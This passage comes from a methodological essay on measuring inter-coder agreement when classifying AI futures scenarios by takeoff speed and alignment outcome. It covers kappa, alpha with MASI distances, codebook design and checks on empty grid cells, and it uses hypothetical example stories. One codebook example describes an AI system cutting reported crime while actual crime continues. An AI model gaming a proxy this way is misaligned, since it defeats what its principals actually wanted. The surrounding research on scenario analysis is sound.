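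For two of the codes whose kappa fell, it dropped to zero even though agreement rose to 97.7 per cent, because one coder used the code once and the other never used it. Neither coder used three other codes in the second sample, so nobody can tell whether the revision improved them. A scenario researcher would have the same problem testing a rewritten definition of slow takeoff on a sample with no slow takeoffs.

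Webb and colleagues added a topic for group experience because the old codebook did not cover students who wrote "we". Keywords and contrasts with neighbouring codes were enough to clarify the topics, but coders had to infer the levels of reflection, so these also needed full excerpts with an explanation of why the code applied. Codes for takeoff speed and alignment outcome will probably need such excerpts and explanations too.

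### Training and smaller steps

Van Enschot and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of annotation projects in linguistics that found higher agreement among trained coders. Average agreement was 86 per cent after intensive training, 75 per cent after light training and 70 per cent without any. The figures come from different projects, so the teams that trained their coders most intensively may also have had clearer categories or easier material.

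Coders may also learn things in training that are not in the codebook. Bernts and Hak (1993) examined five excerpts from conversations between a researcher and two coders. They concluded that coders agree partly because they pick up practical rules that are independent of the coding instructions. Five excerpts can't show how common this is, but an example from Webb and colleagues' study illustrates how it can happen. One student wrote about treating "Leah", who had eaten bad shrimp. The researchers knew that Leah was an orange that had played the patient in a classroom exercise, but an outsider with the same codebook would not have known. Coders of AI scenarios could similarly come to share an unwritten understanding of what a particular author means by "AGI".

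Van Enschot and colleagues ask whether heavily trained coders are still judging the concept or have learned a superficial "trick". Halpin (2024), in *Inter-Coder Agreement in Qualitative Coding*, argues that agreement statistics are appropriate only when the goal is coding that people outside the team could reproduce. The most direct test is therefore to give the written codebook, and nothing else, to people who did not help write it. If the original team reaches a kappa of 0.80 and the newcomers reach 0.55, some of what the team knows is probably missing from the codebook. Vishwarupe and colleagues' second chatbot is not such a test, because the same coders scored both sets of dialogues.

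A calibration test before the main coding begins can catch a coder who understands the rules differently. EITM's *Inter-Coder Reliability* describes a project in which coders first judged whether each of 150 items was relevant to the topic, in the languages they would later code. The researchers then compared each coder with the majority. The majority can be wrong, so a calibration set for takeoff speed should include some passages with explicit dates, where the answer is not in dispute.

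Van Enschot and colleagues also suggest replacing one hard decision with several easy ones, an approach they call promising but do not report testing. In a study of literary criticism, coders had to choose which of 15 characteristics of a novel a critic was evaluating. They could instead have answered a series of yes-or-no questions. For takeoff speed, coders could identify the event that marks human-level AI and the event that marks AI far beyond it, then date each one. A spreadsheet would calculate the time between them.

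If coders get each of four steps right 95 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, they get all four right only 81 per cent of the time. Splitting a judgement into steps therefore improves accuracy only if each step is much easier than the original question. Splitting also shows where coders disagree. If they agree about dates but not about which event counts as human-level AI, more training in reading dates will not help.

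### Sample entries for two variables

The untested entries below illustrate what a codebook for AI scenarios might contain. They define takeoff by elapsed time. Other authors define it by continuity, so a separate variable should record whether AI improves smoothly or in a jump.

| | Takeoff speed | Alignment outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How long does AI take to go from human level to far beyond it? | Whose interests do the AI systems serve in the end? |
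| Start and end points | Start when an AI system first matches human experts at nearly all intellectual work. End when one first far exceeds them at nearly all of it. | Judge the last situation the branch describes. Ignore setbacks that people have reversed by then. |
| Codes | Fast: under one year. Moderate: one to five years. Slow: over five years. No takeoff: AI never reaches the end point. | Broad: people in general. Narrow: a small group, at everyone else's expense. Failed: the systems pursue something nobody wanted. |
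| More than one code | Enter every speed that the dates allow. | Enter every outcome if different AI systems end up serving different interests. |
| Not stated | The text does not date both events. | The text does not describe the outcome. |
| Left open | The author presents several speeds as possible or declines to choose. | The author deliberately supports more than one reading of the ending. |
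| Evidence | Quote the passages that identify and date each event. | Quote a passage that shows what the systems do and who gains or loses. |
| Borderline example | In *Drift*, AI matches scientists "early in the 2030s" and surpasses human understanding in winter 2036. "Early" covers the first four years of a decade, so takeoff lasts between two and seven years. Enter moderate and slow. | A system reduces reported crime, as its developers instructed, while actual crime continues. People wanted less crime, so the target does not serve its purpose. Enter failed. |

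Coders fill in one record per branch, but enter the events that branches share only once.

For takeoff speed, coders would mark part 1 of "What failure looks like" as "not stated" and Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI as "left open". Researchers should list both kinds of text beside the grid, since a failure narrative with no stated speed might belong in the blank cell for slow takeoff.

"Not stated" also needs evidence, such as a list of the chapters the coder searched. Without this requirement, it is the quickest code to enter and would tend to create gaps, as would the rules that count doubtful features as absent.

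Van Enschot and colleagues warn that examples can bias coders, and this risk applies to the borderline examples. A coder who has studied *Drift* may look for calendar dates and overlook other signs of how much time has passed. A full codebook would need several examples of different kinds.

### Codes with more than one value

Allowing several codes complicates the measurement of agreement. If one coder enters "moderate" and the other enters "moderate" and "slow", ordinary kappa counts a complete disagreement, although the coders share a code. Krippendorff's alpha can give partial credit if researchers supply a distance between sets of codes. One such distance is MASI, from Passonneau (2006), in *Measuring Agreement on Set-valued Items (MASI) for Semantic and Pragmatic Annotation*. Its formula is

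distance = 1 − J × M

J is the number of codes that both coders chose, divided by the number that either chose. M is 1 if the two coders' sets of codes are identical, 2/3 if one contains the other, 1/3 if they overlap but each has a code the other lacks, and 0 if they have nothing in common.

For "moderate" against "moderate and slow", J is 1/2 and M is 2/3, so the distance is 0.67. For "fast and moderate" against "moderate and slow", J and M are both 1/3, so the distance is 0.89. Two sets that share no codes have a distance of 1.

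Suppose two coders classify ten stories. They agree that four are fast, two moderate and two slow. For each of the other two stories, one coder enters "moderate" and the other enters "moderate and slow". The average distance between the coders is 2 × 0.67/10, or 0.133. Two sets drawn at random from all 20 would be 0.702 apart on average, so

alpha = 1 − 0.133/0.702 = 0.81

Without partial credit, alpha would be 0.73. The higher figure, with partial credit, is a reasonable summary of the coding, but the coders disagree about two of the four stories that either of them marked as slow. Researchers interested in the slow cells should therefore also report agreement on the slow code alone.

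In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) coded 527 accounts by researchers who had used AI to help write software, recording the task and how each person had checked the result. An account could have several codes, and they measured agreement using alpha with MASI. Median alpha between pairs of coders was 0.76, and alpha for all three coders was 0.70.

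These figures are less informative about the rarest codes. Only 3 per cent of accounts mentioned automated tests, so a sample of 25 accounts, the number in each round of joint coding, had about an even chance of containing none. The finding that such tests are rare also depends on how O'Brien and colleagues interpreted "I tested it". They took it to mean only that the person ran the code, partly because earlier research had found formal tests to be uncommon among scientists. That reading is probably right in most cases, but it makes their result partly dependent on the earlier research.

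Passonneau argues that the level of agreement researchers need depends on how they will use the data, and an alpha of 0.70 would only weakly support a claim that nobody uses a particular method of checking software.

### From pilot to final codes

O'Brien and colleagues' procedure is a useful model. One researcher drafted the codebook from 106 accounts. All three researchers then coded 25 new accounts, discussed their disagreements and revised the rules, and repeated the process with another 25 uncoded accounts. One of them coded the remaining accounts with the final rules, went back to the first 106, and brought 16 ambiguous cases to the group.

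A scenario project would need to be stricter than O'Brien and colleagues in two respects. They added a code after the second round and did not run a new test of the final codebook. They also had a single coder classify most accounts, which is reasonable for estimating percentages across hundreds of accounts but risky when one story can determine whether a cell is empty.

Scenario researchers also have fewer texts to spare. If they have 60 scenarios and develop the rules on 20, only 40 remain unseen. They could instead pilot the rules on similar texts from outside the collection, such as older forecasts or film plots. Once a test on unseen texts shows that the rules work, they should stop changing the rules. If they do make a later change, they need to test the rules again and recode anything coded under the old ones.

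Two people should then code every scenario independently, and the researchers should calculate agreement before the coders talk. Vishwarupe and colleagues calculated kappa from the coders' original answers and only then used a fourth coder to break ties on repair basis in the main data.

Discussion can still improve the final codes, but Halpin notes that coders may trade concessions or defer to whoever is more senior or feels more strongly. An adjudicator who sees the competing codes and supporting passages, but not the coders' names, would have less reason to defer. The adjudicator should also be free to leave a story contested. Researchers should keep the original codes either way, because the checks on an empty cell depend on them.

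### Checks on an empty cell

Some of the checks below are standard practice. Others are proposals that adapt existing methods to scenario grids.

| Check | Status | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement for each variable and category, with intervals | Established | Whether coders agree about the codes that define the cell |
| Strict and lenient counts | Precedent in linguistics; proposed for cells | Whether the blank depends on doubtful codes |
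| Blind recoding of neighbouring stories | Proposed | Whether coders misplaced a story |
| Questions to authors | Informal precedent | Whether coders misunderstood a text |
| Planted stories | Proposed | Whether coders would recognise a story that belongs in the cell |

An overall coefficient can hide a weak category. In one example from Van Enschot and colleagues, two coders judged whether 250 Dutch tweets were sarcastic, and kappa was 0.60. Agreement was 0.95 for the sarcastic tweets and 0.66 for the others, which were much rarer. Agreement on a category here is twice the number of items that both coders put in it, divided by the sum of their totals for it. Halpin mentions a guideline under which coding is reliable if 95 per cent of codes reach 0.80. A codebook with 20 codes could meet it even if the code for slow takeoff failed.

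A strict count includes a story in the cell only if both coders put it there and neither entered an alternative. A lenient count includes it if either coder gave that cell as a permitted reading. Van Enschot and colleagues describe a similar approach in a study of intensified language, where the researcher analysed the cases on which both coders agreed, then each coder's cases separately, and drew firm conclusions only when all the results pointed the same way. This check takes little extra work because the researchers already have the codes.

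Blind recoding focuses on the stories that differ from the empty cell by one category, because these are the most likely to have been misclassified. New coders should receive them mixed with other stories, without knowing the earlier codes or which cell is in question. If they knew that the researchers were looking for slow failures, they might code too many stories that way.

Authors can correct a misreading, as Carlsmith did. If the text doesn't support an author's answer, researchers should report the answer separately and leave the code unchanged. They should also ask neutral questions, such as "How long does the takeoff last?", because an author who hears that a cell is empty may be tempted to say their work fits it.

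Researchers can use planted stories to test whether coders recognize stories from the cell, since the collection may contain none. They could commission short scenarios that belong there, mix them with the real ones and remove them before counting. The writers should work from a plain description of the cell, because stories written from the codebook would be too easy to classify. Some of the stories should be as vague as published fiction often is. The coders should know that the set contains test stories, but not which ones or how many.

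The number of planted stories limits what they can show. If coders recognise all five planted stories, their true success rate could still be as low as 55 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If they recognise 20 out of 20, it could be as low as 86 per cent. Both results apply only to real stories that resemble the planted ones.

### One cell, checked

Suppose researchers use the sample entries to code a new collection of 60 invented scenarios. In the final grid, the cell for slow takeoff and failed alignment is blank, and they write in their draft, "Nobody has written about AI going wrong slowly."

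The checks begin with agreement on the two codes that define the cell. Kappa for "failed" is 0.83, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.67 to 0.99. Both coders applied "slow" to five stories, the first coder alone to three others and the second alone to two others. Kappa for "slow" is 0.62, with an interval from 0.31 to 0.92, so slow takeoff is the more likely source of error.

The cell has a strict count of zero and a lenient count of two. For both *Soft Landing* and *The Wardens*, the coders agreed that alignment had failed, but only one coder considered the takeoff slow, and the adjudicator settled on moderate.

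Two new coders then receive 30 stories, 17 of which are one category away from the cell or describe a failure with no stated speed. Both classify *The Wardens* as moderate. The original coder had timed takeoff from an announcement of human-level AI that a character later admits was a hoax. The new coders disagree about *Soft Landing*, as the old ones did, because the text can support either of two events as the start of takeoff. The story's author, when asked, recalls imagining a takeoff of about eight years, but nothing in the story rules out four, so the classification remains contested.

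Finally, the researchers add eight planted stories, and the original coders recognise six. The interval for their success rate is wide, from 35 to 97 per cent. Both missed stories show the passage of time through characters' ages and give no dates. The coders had followed the codebook and entered "not stated".

The researchers change the rule to accept such clues and reread the failures with no stated speed. In one of them, *Night School*, the heroine is a pupil when AI first matches human experts and has grandchildren by the time it far exceeds them. All four coders had entered "not stated", so neither the agreement figures nor the blind recoding could have exposed the mistake. The claim changes as the evidence comes in:

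| Evidence | Wording it supports |
|---|---|
| Final grid | "We placed none of our 60 scenarios in this cell." |
| Strict and lenient counts | "Our coders agreed on no scenario for this cell, but one coder or the other placed two there." |
| Blind recoding and the author's reply | "We found no clear example among 60 scenarios. *Soft Landing* fits on one reading." |
| Planted stories and rereading | "*Night School* describes a slow takeoff with failed alignment, and *Soft Landing* does on one reading. Our coders missed two of eight test stories, so there may be others." |

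If the rereading had found nothing, the researchers could have kept the third wording and added that their coders recognised six of eight test stories. None of these results would justify the word "nobody" in the draft, because the researchers read only 60 scenarios.
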